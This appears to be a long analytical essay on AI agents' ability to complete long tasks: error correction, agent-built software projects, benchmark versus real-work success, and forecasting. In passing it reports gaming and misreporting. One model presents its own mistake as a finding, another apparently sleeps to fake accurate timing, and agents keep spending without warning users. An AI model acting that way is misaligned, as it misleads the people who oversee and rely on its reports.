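Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models made errors on different moves. A vote among different models might therefore correct errors that copies of one model would share, although the researchers did not test this.

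Real tasks probably resemble Checkers Jumping more than the Towers of Hanoi. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, an agent's repeated runs on the same task usually either all succeed or all fail, so a vote among those runs would often be unanimous and wrong.

### Checking against the world

A check compares a model's answers with something outside the model, such as a test result or the contents of a file, while a vote only compares the answers with each other. Chen and colleagues cite research in which models that reviewed their own reasoning did not reliably improve it without such outside evidence.

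A second agent can collect that evidence. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Alibaba in which a manager agent sets one subtask at a time and an executor carries it out. An auditor then inspects the computer to see what changed. It may read the executor's report but not its reasoning, and it may not alter anything. The manager counts a subtask as finished only if the auditor confirms it.

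The table shows how often Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus completed tasks with and without this arrangement.

| Test | Usual harness | With manager and auditor | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (tasks that mix desktop and command-line work) | 51.8% | 80.7% | 60% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 69.7% | 77.2% | 25% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (desktop workflows) | 2.8% | 8.3% | 6% |

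The same model played all three roles, so a more capable checker can't explain the improvement. Checking may not explain all of it either, because the system also gave each executor a fresh start and kept a written record of progress. On OSWorld the agents still failed more than nine times out of ten. Having an auditor report that a subtask is unfinished helps little if the executor can't do the subtask.

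Auditors are probably most useful for catching agents' false beliefs. In many of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence against the fatal error, but the agents ignored it. An auditor who hasn't read the mistaken reasoning is more likely to take such evidence seriously.

### Dividing months of work into weeks

Cotra suggests that agents may not need a time horizon of a year to do a year's work. She thinks a software project of many person-months may be a collection of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks should be able to keep making progress on a project of any size. Manager agents would spend their working week dividing up the project, worker agents would do the pieces, and written records would mean that no agent had to remember the whole project.

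How much checking and retrying helps depends on whether an agent fails at random or on the same tasks each time. A six-month project is about 1,040 hours of work, or 13 pieces of 80 hours. If an agent completes each piece 80% of the time and nobody can repair a failure, the project succeeds 5% of the time. If a manager can recognise failed pieces and order retries that also succeed 80% of the time, the project needs about 16 attempts instead of 13, or 25% more work. But if the same pieces fail every time, as METR's repeated runs suggest, retrying will never complete two or three of the 13. The manager would have to divide those pieces differently or give them to another model.

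Cotra herself thinks the idea probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from a sense of the bigger picture that no list of assignments captures. She guesses that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers to do without that sense might take two months, or roughly 350 hours. The argument assumes the manager spends only 80. Dividing the work is probably the weakest point in the argument, because errors in the division can ruin a project even when every piece is correct, as the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter showed.

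But agents are cheap to run and can write far more documentation than a human team would put up with. Cotra thinks the approach might work surprisingly well for many software projects.

### Large programs written by agents

Several people have given agents software projects that would take a person months or longer. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes how 16 of Anthropic's agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, reports on teams of agents that rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database, from its 835-page manual. Lin works at Cursor, which sells AI coding tools. Claude also spent seven weeks writing a web browser for Rašić (2026), a software developer who describes the project in *AI is building me a web browser*.

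| Project | Code | Cost | What people did | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 100,000 lines | $20,000 | Built the harness and tests | No 16-bit x86 compiler, among others |
| SQLite copy | 4,645 lines in the cheapest version | $1,339 to $10,565 | Designed the agent team and checked its work for cheating | None that the hidden tests found |
| Web browser | 400,000 lines, plus 500,000 of tests | $7,000 to $10,000 at list prices | Chose which websites had to work and made one management decision | Complex JavaScript applications |

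The programs cost little for their size, and they work. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, and Rašić uses the browser for everyday reading. This is good evidence that agents can carry out projects much longer than the tasks they reliably complete in one go.

The quality of the code is less clear. Chris Lattner, who created some of the best-known compiler software, was generally impressed with the C compiler. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes Lattner comparing it to a "competent textbook implementation" of the kind a strong undergraduate team might produce. *Link* (2026), a blog post on the project, mentions limitations that Carlini tried and failed to fix. Rašić has never looked at the browser's code and doesn't read the language it is written in, so nobody knows how many faults it contains.

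All three projects also copied something that already existed, which made mistakes much easier to find. When Rašić's agents needed to know how a web page should look, they wrote a test, ran it in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, and matched the result. On the BBC's site, all 2,745 elements ended up within two pixels of where Chromium puts them. Lin's agents never saw the tests that graded them, but they had a detailed manual of the correct behaviour.

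People are more likely to write about such projects when they succeed. Luu, in *We should be more ambitious with the software we build*, thinks almost all AI rewrites of existing software are poor. He makes an exception for pgrust, a rewrite of the Postgres database, whose author tested it so thoroughly that he found bugs in Postgres.

People stay more involved when a program already has users. AI helped replace the core scripting engine of Apache SkyWalking, a nine-year-old monitoring tool, in about five weeks, changing some 77,000 lines. Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* (2026) credits close guidance from someone who knew the design and what its users relied on. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a product whose million lines were all written by agents, while people specified the goals and built the feedback loops. OpenAI estimates that this took a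 tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand, but nobody built the product by hand for comparison.

These projects show that agents can do large pieces of work. They are little help in judging whether anyone could have predicted the cost.

### When agents get in each other's way

Rašić's project nearly failed in its first few days. Claude had set many agents to work at once on different features, but they kept editing the same files and spent much of their time resolving the conflicts. Rašić told Claude to finish one feature before starting the next, and the project has gone smoothly since.

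In Lin's experiment, Cursor gave the SQLite task to an older and a newer system for running teams of agents, with the same models and the same time limit. With xAI's Grok 4.5, the old system saved 68,000 changes in two hours, about 70 times as many as the new one. It also produced more than 70,000 conflicts between changes, more than one per change, and the rate was still rising when Cursor stopped it. One file, which 1,173 different agents worked on, had 7,771 of the conflicts. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and reached 80% on the hidden tests.

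The old team behaved like a project past Ford and Taylor's tipping point, where repairs create work faster than they complete it. It also divided the program badly. Planning agents unaware of each other built the same thing twice, and the program grew to 54 packages, including three for SQL, the database's query language. The new team settled on nine packages early and added no more.

The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes how Cursor fixed this. Planners write their decisions in shared documents that the code links back to. A neutral agent settles conflicts, and another splits up files that have grown too large. Cursor also uses several reviewers, with one reading the worker's full record, one seeing only the result, and one seeing only the code. None of them caught everything, but together they were more reliable.

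Since the models were the same, better organisation must explain the difference. Brooks's warning about adding people to late projects seems to apply to agents too, as does the usual remedy of small teams with clear boundaries. Cursor has an interest in showing that its new product beats its old one, but the gap in conflicts is too large for presentation to explain.

Tests can miss damage from poor coordination. With Anthropic's Fable 5 as planner, both the old and the new team eventually passed every hidden test, but the old team used 64,305 lines of code and the new team used 9,908, which would be much easier to maintain.

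### Solar panels and proofs

Human builders also seem to do best when they can divide a project into small, separate units. Solar and wind farms, for example, mostly stay close to budget. A factory can test each solar panel before shipping it, every panel connects in the same way, and a crew can replace a faulty panel without disturbing the others. By contrast, fixing a misplaced pipe in a reactor may require removing whatever the crew has built around it.

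The Towers of Hanoi run resembled a solar farm because it consisted of a million nearly identical units. A browser is more like a reactor, because its parts differ and depend on each other. The record of solar farms suggests that a project's size matters less than how its parts connect. It doesn't show how much modularity contributes by itself, because solar farms have other advantages, such as short construction times.

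Mathematics is the clearest case of work in which a machine can check every step. A mathematician or an AI model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks whether each line follows from the ones before and reports any that doesn't.

Using a checker is much more powerful than voting, because only one attempt has to be right. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 5% of independent attempts. Voting would almost certainly pick something else, or nothing. With a checker, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes is 99.4%. Most of the attempts can share the same mistake, as long as one avoids it.

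On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. Such a check catches sign errors that break a proof, but readers have to find the mistakes in the remaining manuscripts themselves.

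A proof-checking program can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what the mathematician intended.

### What correction needs

Correction works only if something can detect the errors, and better detection can help as much as a better model. An agent that catches and fixes 99% of its errors instead of 90% can complete tasks about ten times as long.

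Retries also have to be cheap, and the first attempt must not do lasting harm. Another vote on a puzzle move costs a fraction of a cent, but another attempt at an 80-hour task costs far more, and a retry can't restore a deleted database that has no backup. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) describes how OpenAI built its ChatGPT advertising product with agents and no human-written code. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments that limit the damage they can do, but unsafe actions were still among the problems.

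The checks should be independent of the work, which can be hard to arrange. If an agent writes both the code and its tests, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. Checking with a different model, a fresh auditor or an existing program is less likely to repeat the mistake.

Finally, the connections between the parts have to stay fixed while agents work on the parts. If one agent changes how a database stores dates, every part that reads dates may break, including parts that had already passed their tests. The new Cursor team could test its nine packages separately because the boundaries between them had stopped changing, whereas the old team was still adding packages while more than a thousand agents edited the same file.

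## Do results on test tasks carry over to real work?

An agent can correct its mistakes only if something reveals them. Test tasks usually make mistakes easier to find because they have clear instructions, a solvable problem, and a program that scores the answer. Many real jobs don't have these. METR calls the features of real work that tests lack "messiness", and they are the main reason to doubt that an agent that completes week-long test tasks could do a week of somebody's job.

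### Messiness

METR has been open about how its tasks differ from real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, a very critical article, quotes METR's own list of five differences:

- A program scores every task, which leaves little room for goals that call for judgement.
- The agent never has to coordinate or compete with other agents.
- Few tasks require it to use a limited resource efficiently.
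- A single mistake rarely does lasting harm.
- Nothing changes unless the agent changes it.

METR listed 16 factors that make a task messy and counted how many applied to each test task that takes people at least a minute. No task in the original suite scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score at least 9, so even the messiest test tasks were fairly tidy.

In METR's 2025 results, agents did worse on messy tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks METR should have made this its headline result. Those models are long out of date, and success improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves. If that continues, messiness will delay agents but not stop them. Suppose an agent's horizon on messy tasks is a tenth of its horizon on tidy ones, and both double every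 3.6 months. Agents would then manage messy tasks of a given length about a year after tidy tasks of the same length.

Automatic scoring can also miss poor work. In August 2025, METR tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the tests 38% of the time, but people who reviewed the work as a whole found none of it ready to use. Typical faults were missing tests and untidy code, which don't affect a score based only on whether the code runs correctly.

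A model may do better on some test tasks than on new problems at work because it has already seen the answers to the test tasks. The largest part of METR's original suite was 46 groups of tasks from HCAST. Witkin identified 35 of these groups. Eleven of the 35 had public solutions, and the tasks were public in another ten.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

Much better data on real work appeared in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI began to publish how often agents finish the tasks its own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains the method. An AI classifier judges from the researchers' sessions whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would have needed, and leaves out those with uncertain outcomes.

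In November, OpenAI published a follow-up report with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work affected agents' success more than its length did. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of jobs that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users).

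Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, wrongly reports the second figure as a failure rate of 75%. The 25% excludes not only failures but also tasks that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in once. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If that share still held in October, when agents completed 35% of these tasks alone, they completed more than 70% in total, with or without help. The share has probably fallen as agents have improved, so the true total may be lower, but it must be well above 35%.

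This also explains an apparent contradiction. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. An intern who finishes a third of day-long jobs without help could still be very useful. In a hypothetical survey, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents.

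OpenAI warns that the rise since March may not be entirely due to better agents, because researchers may have changed what they delegate. The effect could be large. If a fifth of delegated tasks were monitoring jobs and the rest were serving code, agents would complete 36% of them at the success rates above. If monitoring jobs grew to half, agents would complete 52% without improving at either kind of task. OpenAI did see a notable increase in monitoring between January and August. But it also saw researchers delegate more high-level and longer tasks, and if people hand over harder jobs as they come to trust their agents, the figures understate the improvement. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of these two effects was larger.

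Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes probably overstates how well the agents perform, because those tasks are likely to be the messy ones that don't end with a pass-or-fail test.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, similarly finds that AI has automated some parts of the company's AI research, but that people remain involved and the research process as a whole has not sped up significantly.

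### Work that a person has to judge

Epoch AI, a research institute, has tested models on jobs its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background and use the right tools, and Epoch marked their work against the standards it sets for employees. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to let the model do the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

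Hong and colleagues still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if a person had submitted it. The 65% figure also doesn't mean that the models are two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier requirements. The models were good at suggesting research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run.

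In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output too low, and 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, even though its own results contained evidence of the mistake. Fable 5.1 put too much information in a graphic, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style to look at.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that none met the employee standard.

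That result makes models look less capable than they are, because Epoch removes tasks from the test once models can do them. For example, Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task and now partly automates basic charts in its daily work. If Epoch keeps doing this, each new edition will contain mostly tasks that models fail, even if they have learned to do many others.

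METR added tasks that call for judgement to its November suite, and Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The second result is easier to interpret because it has a human comparison. Most people's ideas for new AI tests are probably useless too, so the first result means little unless we know how a capable new employee would do.

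Models may be weak on judgement because of how companies train them. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct results, so it works best where a program can check them. Epoch AI found that recent progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where results are easy to check, and warned that other kinds of work may not have seen the same speedup.

### Are the horizons 33 times too long?

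In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares the 80% horizons that test results imply with those he estimates from OpenAI's and Google's internal data. METR has not measured every model, so he predicts the test-based horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For the models in use at each company, the predicted horizon is 33 times the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

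He also estimates that the best model available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on test tasks. That is 133 times his figure for OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his figure for Google's (about 9 minutes).

OpenAI's data imply a figure of roughly twelve minutes, which is surprisingly short for agents that complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks. If we take the middle of the two bands as 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a curve of METR's type through the October success rates of 46% and 35% reaches 50% at 2.2 hours and 80% at 16 minutes. The curve is so shallow that tasks have to be very short before success reaches 80%.

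One of the three objections Naam lists to his own argument is that the index may be the wrong measure, and it does hide differences between fields. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Lee, gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but on software engineering alone Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. Still, an error of two points could hardly explain a factor of 33, which is about five doublings. If every two points meant five doublings, Astra's horizon would be a thousand times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 162 overall.

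The argument holds without the index. METR's November results put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about 40 hours, or a working week. If the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon is the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is about seven hours, roughly 36 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. That could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare OpenAI's and Google's work with the best model from any company. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with that company's own work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so readers can't check whether the company is far ahead. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

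The strongest objection is that test tasks have solutions, while some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in another team's system, or to pursue an idea that will never work. If a fifth of tasks were like this, nobody could succeed on more than 80%, and the 80% horizon would be practically zero for any worker. The table shows the task length at which agents would succeed on 80% of the tasks that are possible, based on applying the same type of curve to OpenAI's figures.

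| Tasks that nobody could do | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 17 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 78 minutes |

If 30% of tasks are impossible, the October horizon is nearly five times as long, and Naam's ratio falls from 33 to about 7. The rate of progress changes even more. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied. The first row of the table shows similarly little growth since March. In the last row, the horizon tripled in seven months, doubling about every four months, which is close to METR's trend. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the share of impossible tasks, which no one has published, and 30% may well be too high.

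Another reason not to rely on horizons this short is that a slight improvement in agents could change them a lot. Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI hardly changes as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, slightly better agents could raise the 80% horizon from 12 minutes to 30, which alone would cut the ratio from 33 to 13.

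A safer comparison uses success rates at the task lengths OpenAI measured. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a curve as steep as GPT-5's should complete about 89% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of roughly that length without help. Impossible tasks and differences in scoring could explain some of this difference, but probably not all of it. Naam is right that test results overstate what agents can do alone at work, but the size of the gap is less certain than his ratios make it look.

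Progress at the 50% level is also easier to see. In October, agents completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, compared with 23% of tasks half as long in March. The fitted 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. This is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, but much faster than the near-standstill in the first row of the table. With a doubling every five months, a 33-fold gap would take about two years to close.

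### How would a new employee do?

A 46% success rate is hard to interpret without a human success rate on the same tasks, and nobody has published one for OpenAI's tasks. On METR's tasks, the professionals' 50% horizon was only about an hour and a half, and their 80% horizon would be about four minutes on Ord's curve for people. The four-minute estimate is rough, but it suggests that succeeding at 80% of the tasks they are given is a high standard for people unfamiliar with the work.

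People work much faster on code they know well. When METR compared its own engineers with outside professionals on problems from METR's code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. Outsiders spend part of their time on things that a regular would already know. In 50 recordings that METR reviewed of people attempting its test tasks, the participants spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a network connection.

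Witkin concludes that METR's human completion times are inflated, which inflates the time horizons too. This criticism is fair if the question is whether an agent could replace an experienced employee. But an outsider's time is the right comparison for a manager choosing between an agent and a contractor who has never seen the code.

Differences in whose time is measured could explain much of Naam's gap. METR measures tasks mostly in outsiders' hours. If OpenAI's estimates describe how long its own researchers would need, its tasks would take outsiders much longer than the estimates suggest. A 12-minute job for an insider would take an outsider between one and 3.6 hours, and the ratio of 33 would fall to between 2 and 7. By the same conversion, OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks would take an outsider at least ten hours, and agents complete nearly half of them alone. The conversion is based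 on a few problems from one organisation's code, and OpenAI refers only to the time "a human" would take, so this explanation is only a possibility.

A sensible new employee would also ask colleagues questions, but under OpenAI's measure, an agent that needs a colleague's answer no longer counts as working unaided. A fair test would give new employees the same tasks, forbid them to speak to anyone, and count how many they finished.

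### Length, context, goals and feedback

The gap remains when test tasks and real tasks are about equally long, so length is not its main cause. In OpenAI's data, doubling the length lowers the success rate by 11 percentage points, from 46% to 35%, whereas moving from monitoring to serving code lowers it by 54. If each extra hour carried the same risk as the last, doubling the length would have cut success to about 21%. A gap caused by length would have been the best support for the argument from large projects, because it would mean that agents fail on large tasks because of their size, as engineers seem to.

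Missing context probably explains much of the agents' difficulty, given how much faster insiders are. If so, the agents' problem differs from that of most large projects. Engineers on railways and reactors that overran usually knew their sites, suppliers and colleagues. Agents that fail because nobody told them how a company's systems fit together might improve quickly with better documentation, longer memory or access to old messages, but these would not have prevented a nuclear power station's overrun.

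Unclear goals are closer to what goes wrong on large projects. Epoch's models did better on clearly defined work than on open-ended work, and METR's results on judgement tasks suggest the same pattern. Railway promoters also start building before they have decided what the railway should include, and later additions raise the cost. Neither an agent nor a contractor can check work against a standard that nobody has written down. If unclear goals are the main cause, agents will probably do well on the parts of a large project that somebody can specify, but people will still have to write the specifications.

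There is the least evidence about slow feedback. OpenAI's agents did best at watching training runs, where problems may take a long time to appear. When GPT-6 Astra botched its experiment, it promptly got evidence of the mistake but misread it. These tasks, however, take people hours or days, whereas a railway's passenger numbers are known only years after the decision to build. If slow feedback does matter, it would be the most serious of the four for very long projects. Errors would go undiscovered while other work was built on them, as in Cooper's model, and developers would have few finished examples to train better agents on.

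The evidence so far suggests that missing context and unclear goals explain agents' difficulties with real work better than task length does. It can't easily separate missing context from unclear goals, because a request that leaves out what everyone in the office already knows is unclear to an agent even if a colleague would understand it. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same real tasks twice, once with the original request and once with a full brief written by whoever made the request. A sharp rise in success with the brief would show that the agents had lacked information, while little change would show that they had lacked the judgement to use it.

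## How well can people and AI systems predict AI performance?

Test results overstate what agents can do alone at work, so a manager who gives an agent a real job still has to guess how it will turn out. People also guess how much AI will speed up their own work, and forecasters guess what next year's models will do. Researchers have checked all of these guesses against outcomes and found that some were too high and others too low.

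### Developers predicting their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known evidence, a randomized trial at METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor's code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

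The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). If the developers correctly estimated that a task would take 100 minutes without AI, they would have predicted 76 minutes with AI, believed afterward that it had taken 80, and actually taken 119, which is 57% longer than predicted.

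A general overestimate of the tools seems to explain this error better than the planning fallacy, or optimism about one's own plans, because outsiders made it too. Economists predicted a 39% time saving and machine learning experts 38%, so people with no stake in the tasks were even further off than the developers doing them. The developers also had little chance to learn from experience, because they did each task only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

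METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. The ten developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

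This kind of selection can hide most of the benefit. Imagine a developer with eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time, and two 20-hour tasks that it cuts to two hours each. AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer submits only the eight short tasks, the experiment will show a saving of 10%.

METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. The 19% slowdown therefore describes the tools of early 2025 and shouldn't be quoted as the effect of AI on developers today. The gap between what developers believed and what happened is still a good reason to distrust self-reported speedups, including the very large ones some developers now report.

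### Agents predicting whether they will succeed

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 coding tasks, most of which required changes to several files. A second copy of each model, which could read the code but not run it, then estimated the chance of success.

The last two columns of the table show how well the estimates separated successes from failures. They give the chance that a model rated a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 50% is no better than guessing.

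| Model | Actual success | Average prediction after seeing the finished work | Ranking before the work began | Ranking after seeing the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% |

GPT-5.2-Codex was about as overconfident as the students in Buehler's second study, although the comparison is loose, since the students were predicting dates.

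All three models ranked tasks slightly less accurately after seeing the finished code. The differences are within the margin of error, but they fit Kahneman and Tversky's idea that the details of a plan distract people from the odds. One model gave a task a 45% chance of success when it had seen only the request, because a necessary setting would be hard to find. It raised this to 82% after reading the proposed code, which looked sensible but failed.

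Asking the models to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the code was correct, reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this only lowered every estimate by about the same amount. Kaddour and colleagues got much better calibration for that model by rescaling its estimates to match its actual success rate. Rescaling corrects the average, as an uplift does for road budgets, but can't show which tasks will fail. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends using agents' stated confidence to rank tasks, and recalibrating it before treating it as a probability.

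AI models can remain overconfident even after seeing their own failures. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding contracts in a row. Each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the researchers chose them so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. The models could see all their earlier results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to turn down about half the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. But every model went on predicting success more than half the time. This is close to the planning fallacy in its original sense, because the predictions were more optimistic than the record the models had been shown. Nine contracts is a short record, though, and these models had to answer without reasoning first.

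Agents can judge some kinds of work much better once they have finished. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five models on research questions that required many web searches. At the final step, the models gave a random success higher confidence than a random failure 85% of the time. Halfway through, the figure was 60% at best. Li and colleagues think this is because agents often drop one line of search for another, so their early confidence is about a line they later abandon. On the hardest-to-search questions, agents switched 8.5 times per run. The paper recommends letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low, which worked better than interrupting it.

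The final estimates were probably better than those for code because a researcher can check an answer against every clue in the question. Code can look right and still fail, and Kaddour's models weren't allowed to run it.

AI systems can do well at forecasting in general. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus, a difference far too small to be significant. A year earlier the gap was about 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another set of questions, comparing AI models with superforecasters, who are people with excellent records of predicting world events.

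Coding agents might predict their performance better if they had a record of similar cases. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes a system that bases an agent's confidence on how its past attempts turned out. On AppWorld, a test that uses simulated phone apps, the system's score for ranking Claude Sonnet 4.6's successes above its failures rose from 63% with a hundred past attempts to 81% with the full collection. This is a version of the outside view, which seems to help agents as it helps people.

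### Agents predicting time and cost

AI agents mostly overestimate how long tasks will take them, which is the opposite of the planning fallacy. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents to forecast how long they would need for each of 222 tasks, then timed them doing the work. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, but the median run took 13 minutes for Claude Fable 5.1, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Depending on the agent, 63% to 83% of forecasts were too long, and the typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8.

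The error depended only slightly on task length. When a task took 100 times as long, Fable's and Sol's forecasts were about 60 times as long, and Astra's were about 170 times as long. Two of the three results are statistically compatible with forecasts that grow in exact proportion to task length.

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that models overestimated how long they would take on 68 shorter tasks by a factor of four to seven, predicting minutes for work that took seconds. This may be because models learn about durations mostly from text describing how long tasks take people. But Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that two models estimated a skilled professional would take three to four times as long as the models themselves, so these models make some allowance for their own speed.

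Following a schedule is a separate skill. When the researchers told agents to work for a set time, Astra finished within 5% of that time in 63% of runs, and Fable did so in 4%. However, in 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish early and then slept until the time was up, which would look like excellent estimation to anyone who saw only the timings.

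AI agents tend to underestimate their own costs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) let eight models inspect the code for 500 coding tasks and asked them to predict how many tokens they would use. All eight predicted too few, and their predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use. The underestimates were worst for the text a model has to read, where predictions stayed low even when actual use reached millions of tokens. Costs are hard to predict partly because they vary so much between runs of the same task. The most expensive of four runs typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much.

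The time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how many tokens an AI system will use on it. About 7% of the tasks that experts estimated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task estimated at over an hour.

Agents also spend too much on tasks they can't do. The models in Bai's study used more tokens on tasks they all failed than on tasks they all solved. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that five leading agents underestimated how much more of their budget they would need, and kept spending when they were unlikely to finish instead of warning the user.

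Most of this evidence comes from short tasks. Kaddour's coding runs lasted up to about 15 minutes, and the typical AgentTime run was shorter. Agents may misjudge week-long jobs by a different amount, or even in the opposite direction.

### Forecasts of AI progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers had also underestimated it, but by less, while leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

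Some of the misses were very large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By September, AI had reached 94%.

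Forecasts of time horizons were closer but also too low. When the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave median predictions of 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. Todd reports that models reached three hours in April.

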